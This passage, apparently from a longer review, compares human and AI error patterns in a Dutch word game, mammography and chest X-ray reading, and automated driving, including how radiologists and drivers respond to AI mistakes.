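A Dutch word game shows how two solvers can make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses puzzles that each give three clues to a single word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all lead to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, the drink's name and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and got 54% right on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, got 89%.

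When van Noord and Voors sorted the wrong answers by hand, Sol's looked much like a person's. Excluding blanks and answers that turned out to be acceptable, the best person to attempt the whole test made 31 errors, all of which fitted one or two of the clues. Sol made 18 errors, of which 16 fitted one or two of the clues and two were wrong forms of the right word. But the person showed more clearly which puzzles they couldn't solve, leaving 47 blank, while Sol failed to produce an answer to seven.

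Sol and the people often failed on different puzzles. Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. The published scores imply a kappa of about 0.12 between one person and Sol, compared with about 0.33 between two people, but Sol's much higher accuracy limited its kappa with a person to at most about 0.26. Human difficulty still helped predict Sol's errors. Sol failed 27.5% of the puzzles that no person solved and 4.7% of those that all three people solved. Just over half of its errors were on the 43 puzzles that no person solved.

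LeGris and colleagues found a similar split in the grid puzzles. Human and model success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models and settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A model could therefore make familiar mistakes on puzzles where a person would not expect any.

Both views can be right. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that models fail on tasks that people find easy, while the grid puzzles show that models' wrong answers often resemble human ones. The exam contains both results, since many of the failures were miscounts by one, a human kind of error. Each study's choice of cases also favours its conclusion. The exam's questions had to be ones that most people could answer and at least one model could not, whereas the grid study tested its classifiers only on puzzles that people and models had both sometimes failed.

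The grid study is also biased towards recognisable mistakes, because its search begins with the correct rule and allows only a few edits. Edits could replace lines but not add them, so the search would probably miss a more elaborate rule that a solver had invented. About half of the errors remain unexplained and may be complicated, random or unlike anything a person would do.

Similar answers can also have different causes. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared people's descriptions of film scenes with those of several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models' descriptions were about as accurate as the best human ones. But when the researchers covered a third of the picture at a time, the part that most affected a model's description sometimes differed from the part that most affected people's. A model and a person who agree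 about a full scene may therefore disagree when part of it is hidden.

Knowing the typical form of a mistake is most useful to a supervisor who is already reviewing a case. The supervisor can test a proposed rule against every example, or a word against all three clues, whether a person or a model suggested it. To choose which cases to review, the supervisor needs to know where the model fails, and human difficulty was a better guide to that in the word game than in *Humanity's First Exam*.

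## Radiology: what AI and radiologists miss, and which AI errors readers catch

Radiology allows a direct comparison of human and AI errors because radiologists and AI programs read the same images, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows which reading was correct. Most of the research is on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. A reader can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm by calling a healthy woman back for more tests. AI programs score how suspicious an image or a spot looks and recommend a recall if the score passes a threshold.

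A program's error pattern depends largely on that threshold. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, pooled studies that ran the program Transpara on real screening examinations. With the threshold at 3 out of 10, the program raised a false alarm in 72% of examinations and missed a cancer in 0.02%. At 9, the figures were 11% and 0.12%. A radiologist who has learned that the software hardly ever misses a cancer may therefore have to relearn its error rates after the threshold changes.

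### Which cancers each one misses

The cancers that AI programs miss tend to be small. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, searched 1,829 examinations from six European centres for cancers on which radiologists and a program from the company Lunit had disagreed. They found 26 usable cases. The 15 cancers that the program missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that people missed. Fourteen radiologists then reviewed all 26 cases. They rated cancer "very likely" in 33% of their readings of the human misses and 20% for the program's misses. Van Winkel and colleagues suspect that people had often overlooked a suspicious area, while the program had scored the cancer too low, sometimes only slightly.

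A radiologist would expect a small, faint tumour to be difficult, so the program's misses are less surprising than the human ones. But there were only 26 cases, and ten of the 11 human misses came from one centre, in Padua. The selection is also hard to follow, because the stated rule counted a cancer as a human miss if even one of its several readers had passed it over, and that should have produced far more than 11 cases among some 420 cancers. The finding about the program has better support, since Zeng and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of nearly 123,000 examinations in which the tumours the AI missed were generally smaller than those it found.

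*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of cancers, from 454 women in Seoul who had recovered from cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. The researchers ran Lunit's program on the mammograms and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports to see how far the misses overlap.

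| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The program and the radiologists agreed on 350 of the 454 cancers, or 77%. Given how many each found, they would have agreed on about 51% if their errors were unrelated, so kappa is (0.771 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.54. Wolff and colleagues found a much lower kappa, 0.37, between people and a vision model on distorted photographs. Radiologists also missed 145 of the 183 cancers the program missed, compared with about 85 expected by chance. A radiologist working alone would have caught only about a fifth of the program's misses.

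Some of those 145 cancers may be invisible on any mammogram. The hospital also used ultrasound and MRI, and when only those scans showed a cancer, Jung and colleagues analysed the woman's most recent mammogram from the previous 12 months. If half of the 145 mammograms showed no trace of the tumour, leaving them out would lower kappa to about 0.38. So the high kappa partly reflects the limits of mammography, which affect the radiologists and the program alike. The radiologists also had earlier mammograms and ultrasound results, which the program lacked.

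The program's false alarms overlapped much less with the radiologists'. The program flagged 28 of 454 similar women whose cancer had not returned, and radiologists had already cleared 25 of those 28.

In the Seoul data, 68% of the 38 cancers that only radiologists found were in women whose earlier operation had conserved the breast, compared with 41% of the cancers that only the program found. A supervisor could also learn this pattern. Lunit developed the program for general screening, and Jung and colleagues suggest that surgical scars in the images may have made it less accurate.

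### The right breast but the wrong spot

A program can correctly recommend a recall for the wrong reason. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit's program on 600 difficult cases that the British screening service uses to check its staff, and compared it with 1,258 of those staff. (Lunit funded the work but had no part in producing it.) In five breasts with cancer, the program's score was high enough for a recall, but it did not flag every tumour. It failed to flag five of the eight tumours in these breasts, and four of those five had no mark at all.

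In one of these cases the cancer appeared as a 17 mm distortion of the tissue, and 91% of the human readers found it. The program marked it too, but scored it 7, below the recall threshold of 10. It gave a score of 15 to an area behind the nipple that few readers, if any, had marked. Taib and colleagues warn that a mistake like this could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A radiologist could also miss the cancer by checking the highest-scoring spot, seeing nothing wrong and cancelling the recall.

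Such cases are rare, at five of 318 breasts with cancer, and they occur with human readers too. The average human reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts with cancer but correctly located and flagged only 83.2% of the tumours, while the program's figures were 88.7% and 87.5%. The program left 13 tumours unmarked, and most of these were also hard for people. A median of 63% of readers missed them, compared with an average of 17% for all tumours. Most accuracy studies would not reveal errors of location. Only one of the seven studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed looked at where the marks fell.

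Ordinary X-rays of bones and chests provide clearer examples of non-human errors. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (2022), Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues gave ten mock exams, containing 300 radiographs in total, to 26 newly qualified radiologists and a commercial program called Smarturgences. The program misread 14 of the 148 radiographs that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. It missed two broken foot bones that all 26 radiologists saw, and it reported a fracture in a child's healthy shoulder. It also missed a case of Paget's disease, a bone disorder that its developers had not trained it to detect. But it correctly read ten of the 20 radiographs that most radiologists misread.

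Even so, how hard radiologists found a radiograph was a fair guide to whether the program would misread it. The program was wrong on 9% of the radiographs that nearly all radiologists read correctly and on 50% of those that most of them misread. The published totals imply an error rate of about a third for the ones in between, leaving out body parts the program couldn't read. The program therefore showed difficulty alignment, though it also made a few bizarre errors. It labelled each finding as certain or doubtful, which gave readers a useful warning, since 88% of the certain findings were correct, compared with 51% of the doubtful ones. This version is now four years old, so newer versions may not make the same mistakes.

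### How wrong advice affects readers

In all of these comparisons, the radiologists had not seen the AI's output. Radiologists who have seen a wrong answer may do much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

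| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare different mammograms, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading cases without help. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, made that kind of comparison with chest X-rays. Five radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, once on their own and three times with invented AI results that were wrong for 12 of them. When the results labelled four lung cancers as normal, the radiologists missed 21% to 33% of them, depending on how they saw the result, compared with 3% on their own. When the results labelled eight healthy chests as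 abnormal, the radiologists' false alarms rose from 51% to between 81% and 86%.

How the AI result was presented seemed to matter. The radiologists missed the four cancers 33% of the time when the AI result was only a word, "normal" or "abnormal", and 21% of the time in the session where the AI also drew a box around anything it called abnormal. They raised slightly fewer false alarms when they believed the AI result would not stay in the patient's file. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. With only four cancers and five readers, these differences could easily change in a larger study.

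Readers can also be misled when the AI marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers could find most of these cancers unaided, so they would have caught more of the AI's misses by reading without it.

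Experience may help people reject false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. The software had wrongly marked harmless features such as loops in a blood vessel. Without its marks, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings that these spots were not aneurysms. With the marks, this fell to 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The three specialists' share was 63% both times. The marks also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms. They found all of them with the marks and 69% without.

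### When readers overrule the AI

A more recent mammography study seems to point the other way. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, imitated a screening service in which a second reader checks the first reader's marks and makes the final decision. The images came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A commercial program was the first reader for about half of the readings, and one of five radiologists was the first reader for the rest. Four other radiologists did the second readings. All marks appeared as identical boxes, and the second readers learned who had made them only half of the time. (One of the authors is affiliated with Hera-MI, the program's maker.)

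Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI rather than from a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that their readers examined AI opinions more critically, which is the opposite of automation bias. Their published totals for wrong opinions that second readers did not overturn combine AI and human first readers.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader's decision was correct |
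|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 943 (94%) |

Although their whole task was to check someone else's reading, the second readers corrected just 213 of 446 errors (48%). They also overturned 68 of 1,314 correct results.

The readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits that are nearly always harmless. They corrected 46% of those on microcalcifications, which are finer and more often a sign of cancer, and only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist can often recognise a coarse deposit at a glance, but a benign mass can look very much like a tumour, and telling them apart may take an ultrasound or a biopsy. These rates apply only to false alarms, so they don't show which of the AI's missed cancers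 the readers caught.

The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot than the radiologists'. Of its 304 false marks, 33 were on macrocalcifications and 23 were on places where two experts could see only normal tissue. Few radiologists would flag either. The statistical model accounted for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obviously wrong it was. Readers may therefore have corrected AI errors more often because of the kind of mistake, and not only because they were more suspicious of the AI.

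Some of this looks like suspicion of the AI. When readers knew that the first reader was the AI, they made a correction in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. These seem to be shares of all AI-first readings, including those where the AI was right, so they are not detection rates. The readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had correctly marked. In six of the 13 cases, they didn't know that the mark came from an AI, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation.

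Although the AI was better at detection, final decisions were correct less often when it read first (80.8% of readings) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI's specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly cleared, was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, and the second readers did not fully make up for this.

### Why the results differ

Dratsch and colleagues compared right AI advice with wrong AI advice, while Sossavi and colleagues compared wrong AI opinions with wrong human ones, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A reader can accept half of the AI's errors and still accept a colleague's errors more often. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI.

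The form of the advice probably matters too. A reader who doubts a BI-RADS category has to reassess the whole mammogram, while a reader who doubts a box has only one place to check and may see at once that the suspicious spot is a harmless deposit. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with detecting lesions than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls it an untested hypothesis. The aneurysm study suggests that marking specific places may not be enough for beginners. They still followed the software's false alarms, presumably because they couldn't yet tell a loop in a vessel from an aneurysm.

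Another difference is that Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong answers themselves, while Sossavi and colleagues used the mistakes of a working program, including some that hardly any radiologist would make. If bizarre errors are easier to reject, a study with invented errors may overstate or understate how often people would accept a real system's errors, depending on how plausible the invented ones are.

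Preparation may also have mattered. The readers in Dratsch's experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the system. Sossavi's second readers first received a one-page summary of the program's accuracy and common failures. Every reader got the summary, so we can't tell whether it helped.

The frequency of errors can't explain much of the difference, because it was similar in both studies. The advice in Dratsch's test was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and Sossavi's program was 74% accurate on its own. Sánchez objects that the advice in Dratsch's test was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use are. Neither study shows what readers do when errors are rare and most women are healthy. Sossavi and colleagues calculated that, at the cancer rate of real screening, their readers would have recalled 17% to 21% of women. Readers in a large Swedish trial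 recalled about 2%. Readers in an experiment full of cancers, with no earlier mammograms for comparison, are clearly much more suspicious than readers at work.

### What readers believed about the AI's weaknesses

Several of these studies measured readers' general opinion of the AI, but none measured whether readers knew which cases it was likely to get wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists how accurate they thought the system was. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students how much they trusted a program that was wrong on nine of 21 sets of bone X-rays. Trust fell over the course of the study, but readers can lose trust in a program without knowing which of its answers to reject, and the program's feedback still reduced accuracy when it was wrong.

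Shelmerdine and colleagues came a little closer to measuring such knowledge by asking radiologists, after each mock exam, to guess on a ten-point scale how well an AI would have done. The average guess stayed between 6.0 and 6.6, while the AI's actual scores, on the images it could read, ranged from 58% to 96%. The radiologists' guesses were reasonable on average but barely differed between the AI's worst exam and its best.

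The most specific evidence about readers' beliefs comes from the comments Kim and colleagues collected. Many readers assumed that the developers had tuned the aneurysm software to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. That belief could easily lead to the kind of misses that the British eye-tracking study found. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. A better mental model of the software would not be enough for these two, since they could recognise a false alarm and still order the scan.

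Trainees' reasons for changing their ratings or confidence also suggest that some were reassured without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Residents who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, including that they had overlooked something the AI flagged and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

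### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on how radiologists and AI perform together in routine practice comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in January 2026, and Sánchez summarises them alongside two earlier reports. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

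With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Cancers that appear between screening rounds can reveal new kinds of misses that a higher detection rate could hide. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

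The equal specificity suggests the radiologists were good at rejecting false alarms. In an interim analysis of the trial, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm after the radiologists' final decision. In the studies that Zeng and colleagues pooled, Transpara on its own raised false alarms in about 11% of examinations, even at a high threshold. If the software in the trial had a roughly similar rate, the radiologists dismissed most of its false alarms, and did so in real clinics, where cancer is rare.

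It is less clear how radiologists found the additional cancers. The program may have marked tumours that they would have overlooked, or its risk scores may have led them to look more closely at the mammograms that contained tumours. The program also scored some cancers too low, and the results don't show how many of these the radiologists found anyway.

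## Driving automation: how it fails, and whether drivers who understand it respond sooner

A driver whose automated car is heading for a stopped vehicle has only a few seconds to respond, unlike a radiologist, who can look again at a doubtful mark on a scan. The driver may also have had nothing to correct for the previous half hour.

How much a driver has to supervise depends on the type of automation. Driver assistance controls a car's speed, and often its steering, while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. The best-studied example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Engineers call a system Level 2 if it controls both speed and steering. A Level 4 car does all the driving under set conditions, such as within certain parts of a city, and needs nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's robotaxis are Level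 4.

When a driverless car makes a mistake, nobody on board corrects it. With driver assistance, a crash often means that both the system and the driver failed, and crash records omit the failures that drivers correct in time. Driverless cars are therefore better for studying how automation errs, and driver assistance is better for studying how well people supervise it.

### Where driverless cars crash

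Waymo compares how many crashes its cars have had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows the main types of crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
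| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of every type than expected from human drivers, but the reduction was much larger for some types, so the mix of crashes is very different. The published rates imply that rear-end collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end collisions per mile as human drivers, but someone who saw only a list of Waymo's crashes might conclude that the cars are unusually prone to them.

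In most of these collisions, another driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, in which Waymos had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead twice, while another vehicle ran into a Waymo 13 times. Per mile, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

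Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes every American operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. For human drivers as a whole, that ratio is one to one, since every such crash has a car in each position.

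The ratio would make a car that brakes for no reason look better than it is, because other drivers would run into it more often. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars no more often than they hit human-driven cars, which is also evidence against it.

Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh's explanation for the missing crashes, which is that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. Many typical human errors are therefore absent, but it is much harder to say which errors take their place. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes, which is too few to establish an error pattern. The rest mostly involved mistakes by other road users.

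Automated cars do look unusual in how often they are stationary when a sideswipe happens. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, Jang found that the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The 65% figure doesn't separate cars that stopped sensibly to let someone pass from cars that stopped in a bad place.

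Official investigations provide a few individual cases. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably worsening the injuries. Most human drivers would realise they had hit someone and would stop where they were, so this is plausibly a non-human error. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Human drivers hit children near schools too, so the collision alone doesn't show that the car failed in an unusual way. Teoh and colleagues point out that such prominent cases may not be typical of driverless cars' crashes.

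### Problems with the comparison

Until June 2025, American operators had to report any physical contact, even slight, whereas most data on human drivers come from police reports. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' accounts of 736 incidents and judged that only 22% might have been reported to the police if ordinary drivers had been involved. People also do not report about a third of crashes with injuries. Waymo raises its human benchmark to account for this underreporting, but acknowledges that a national correction may not be right for every city.

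Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes they counted still happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Neither comparison separates careful human drivers from drunk or distracted ones, so a car that does better than the average driver may still do worse than an attentive one.

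Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the automated cars' crashes and 66% of the human-driven cars' crashes. Counting only automated cars with someone inside raised the automated cars' figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap.

Jang also found that towing is a misleading sign of a serious crash, because operators tow automated cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. When any tow counted as evidence of severity, serious crashes involving a reversing vehicle seemed about ten times as common among automated cars as among human-driven ones, but no such crashes remained when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

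Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts by crash type. It was right about 74% of the time where official records allowed a check. Its mistakes made single-vehicle crashes look more common than they were, so they can't explain the shortage of those crashes. The records don't allow the same check for turns across another vehicle's path, but the model would have to miss more than half of them to produce the whole difference. The model was less reliable at identifying who hit whom. Of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car hit the other party, the model agreed on only seven. Operators write the accounts, and their wording seems to have influenced the model. Jang used the contact points instead to determine who hit whom.

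These choices may help explain why an earlier study's results seem to conflict with Jang's. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. As Jang reports, they found that crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles were less likely in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. They estimated the odds of a crash within matched conditions, whereas Jang compared the mix of crashes among driverless cars alone. Abdel-Aty and Ding's sample also included vehicles with a person supervising, so some of those crashes may reflect poor supervision as well as poor automation.

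Crash counts for driver assistance are even harder to interpret. Most Level 2 crash reports involve Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Researchers have to stage failures of these systems to find out how well drivers catch them.

### A test of better-informed drivers

*The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) tested whether drivers who understand adaptive cruise control better respond sooner when it fails. The researchers ran the study in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa, with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity.

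The researchers began by asking 231 volunteers four multiple-choice questions about the system. Volunteers with at most one right answer could join the weak group, and those with at least three could join the strong group. They turned away the 91 people who got two right. Training then widened the difference. The weak group saw a short presentation on how to switch the system on and off and set the speed. The strong group also saw diagrams and descriptions of what the system could and couldn't do in various situations. During a practice drive, a researcher gave the weak group only basic answers to their questions but told the strong group, for example, that the radar detects only what is directly ahead and may notice merging vehicles late.

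Before the main drive, everyone took a longer test, which included pictures of road scenes where they had to predict what the car would do.

| | Strong group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 39 | 39 |
| Had driven a car with the system before | 18 | 3 |
| Correct answers about what it does | 94% | 79% |
| Correct answers about its limitations | 92% | 47% |
| Collisions during the main drive | 3 | 5 |

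Most of the questions about limitations were true-or-false, so the weak group's score was little better than guessing. They knew what the system was for but had little idea when it would fail.

The main drive lasted about 40 minutes and included three hazards that the simulated system did not respond to. In the first, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a slow motorcycle, and the driver's car sped up towards it. The second was roadworks revealed in the same way. In the third, a car that the driver had been following for about six minutes drifted towards the edge of the lane, and the system lost track of it and accelerated. Traffic in the next lane made it hard to swerve around the hazards, so drivers usually had to slow down first.

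A person would be unlikely to speed up because the car in front had moved slightly to one side. Drivers who can easily see a motorcycle may also assume that their car has detected it. This is human projection, the assumption that the same things are hard or easy for an AI as for people.

Among drivers who switched the system off, the strong group did so sooner, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also kept further from the hazard (p = 0.04). Gaspar and colleagues show the response times only in charts, and they warn that times are hard to compare between events because the points where timing started were somewhat subjective. Drivers with higher test scores tended to switch the system off sooner in all three events, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.36, so the scores accounted for about 10% to 13% of the variation in response time.

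Understanding the system made less difference to whether drivers switched it off at all. All but one driver did so at the roadworks, and the two groups were about equally likely to do so when the car ahead drifted. The strong group was more likely to intervene only with the motorcycle. Seven of the eight collisions involved the motorcycle, five of them in the weak group. It may simply have been the most difficult hazard, but it was also the first one the system missed, so even the weak group had seen the system fail by the time they reached the others.

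The strong group might have been readier to switch the system off for any reason. A fourth event partly tests this. The vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a car doing 30 mph, and the system detected it and slowed down. Nine drivers in the strong group left the system on, compared with 16 in the weak group, so better-informed drivers intervened more often when they didn't strictly need to. But those who intervened were no quicker than the drivers who intervened in the weak group. A general readiness to brake would probably have made them quicker here too, so they seem to have responded faster to the missed hazards because they expected those particular failures.

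The study's main weakness is that it did not assign drivers to groups at random. Many more of the strong group had used the system before, and people who know about car technology may differ in other ways, such as how closely they watch the road. *Advanced vehicle technology*, which also reports on 78 drivers using adaptive cruise control in a simulator, found that those with better mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive, but the difference faded as they spent more time with the system. Some of the strong group's advantage may therefore have come from seeing the hazard earlier, though knowing the system's limitations well could itself be a reason to keep looking.

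### Six months with a new car

Most people learn about driver assistance by using it. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested their knowledge of the system six times over about six months. Their average score rose from 69% to 75%, which could be due to chance, but there was almost certainly a real increase in their confidence in their answers, from 71% to 84%.

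The averages hide large differences between owners. By the end, 12 of the 37 were sure of themselves without knowing the system well, with an average score of only 67% but a confidence of 90%. Their scores had dropped by about four points since the start, while their confidence had risen by more than 18. Carney and colleagues formed this group using the final scores, which makes a decline more likely to appear.

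Twenty-seven owners then took the same simulator drive as in the first study. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they responded to any of the three missed hazards. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which was probably too small to settle the question. With 27 people, a correlation as strong as those in the first study would reach statistical significance less than half the time. When the researchers pooled the owners with the original two groups, higher scores were associated with faster responses. But the pooled data include the original groups' large differences in experience and training, so they aren't independent confirmation.

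Overall, the owners fell between the two original groups in both knowledge and speed of response. They responded about as quickly as the strong group to the drifting car but more slowly to the motorcycle, possibly because owners often see cars drift within a lane and seldom come up behind a slow motorcycle. Carney and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers became less aware of limitations they had not encountered on the road.

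### Knowledge, bias and trust

A test score can make drivers look better informed than they are. In *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers’ Mental Model*, Huang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 287 Chinese owners of cars with Level 2 systems, some of which can also change lanes and overtake. The owners rated their agreement with 49 statements about what the system could and couldn't do, 34 of which were true. An owner who agreed with every statement would get 69% right without knowing anything about the system.

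To separate knowledge from this kind of bias, Huang and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a real signal from noise. The hit rate is how far a driver agrees with true statements, and the false-alarm rate is how far the driver agrees with false ones. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In their standard form, the measures are:

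knowledge (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A driver who agrees equally often with true and false statements has a d′ of zero. A negative c indicates a tendency to agree. For statements about the functions of adaptive cruise control, drivers had an average d′ of 0.4 and an average c of −1.1. A driver with those scores would agree with about 90% of the true statements and 82% of the false ones.

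Drivers with more trust in their system were more likely to believe that it had the functions the survey described, whether real or invented. Trust was not associated with how well drivers could tell the two apart. Some of the bias may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements, since drivers also tended to agree with statements about limitations. But that habit can't easily explain the link with trust, because more trusting drivers were no more likely than others to agree with those statements.

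People who had owned their car for more than a year knew no more about its automation than newer owners, and less about how it kept to its lane. Huang and colleagues suggest that failures are too rare to correct drivers' mistaken beliefs, and that months of smooth driving strengthen those beliefs. The sample was far from typical, since 262 of the 287 participants were men and the researchers recruited participants through online groups for car owners.

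Trust may be a poor guide to how drivers will respond, as well as to what they know. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared regular users of the system with drivers who had never used it. Each of the 26 drivers took two simulator drives, one with the system and one without, and encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane both times. Both groups were at greater risk of hitting it when the system was on. Among the regular users, the margin of safety was strongly related to their mental model of how the system would behave in that situation, but not detectably to their trust in it.

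Meeting the stopped vehicle also improved the drivers' mental models but left their trust unchanged. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. But the results suggest that asking drivers what the car will do in a particular situation is more useful than asking how much they trust it.

### Watching the hazard and waiting

Knowing that a system has limits may not be enough, even for a driver who is watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

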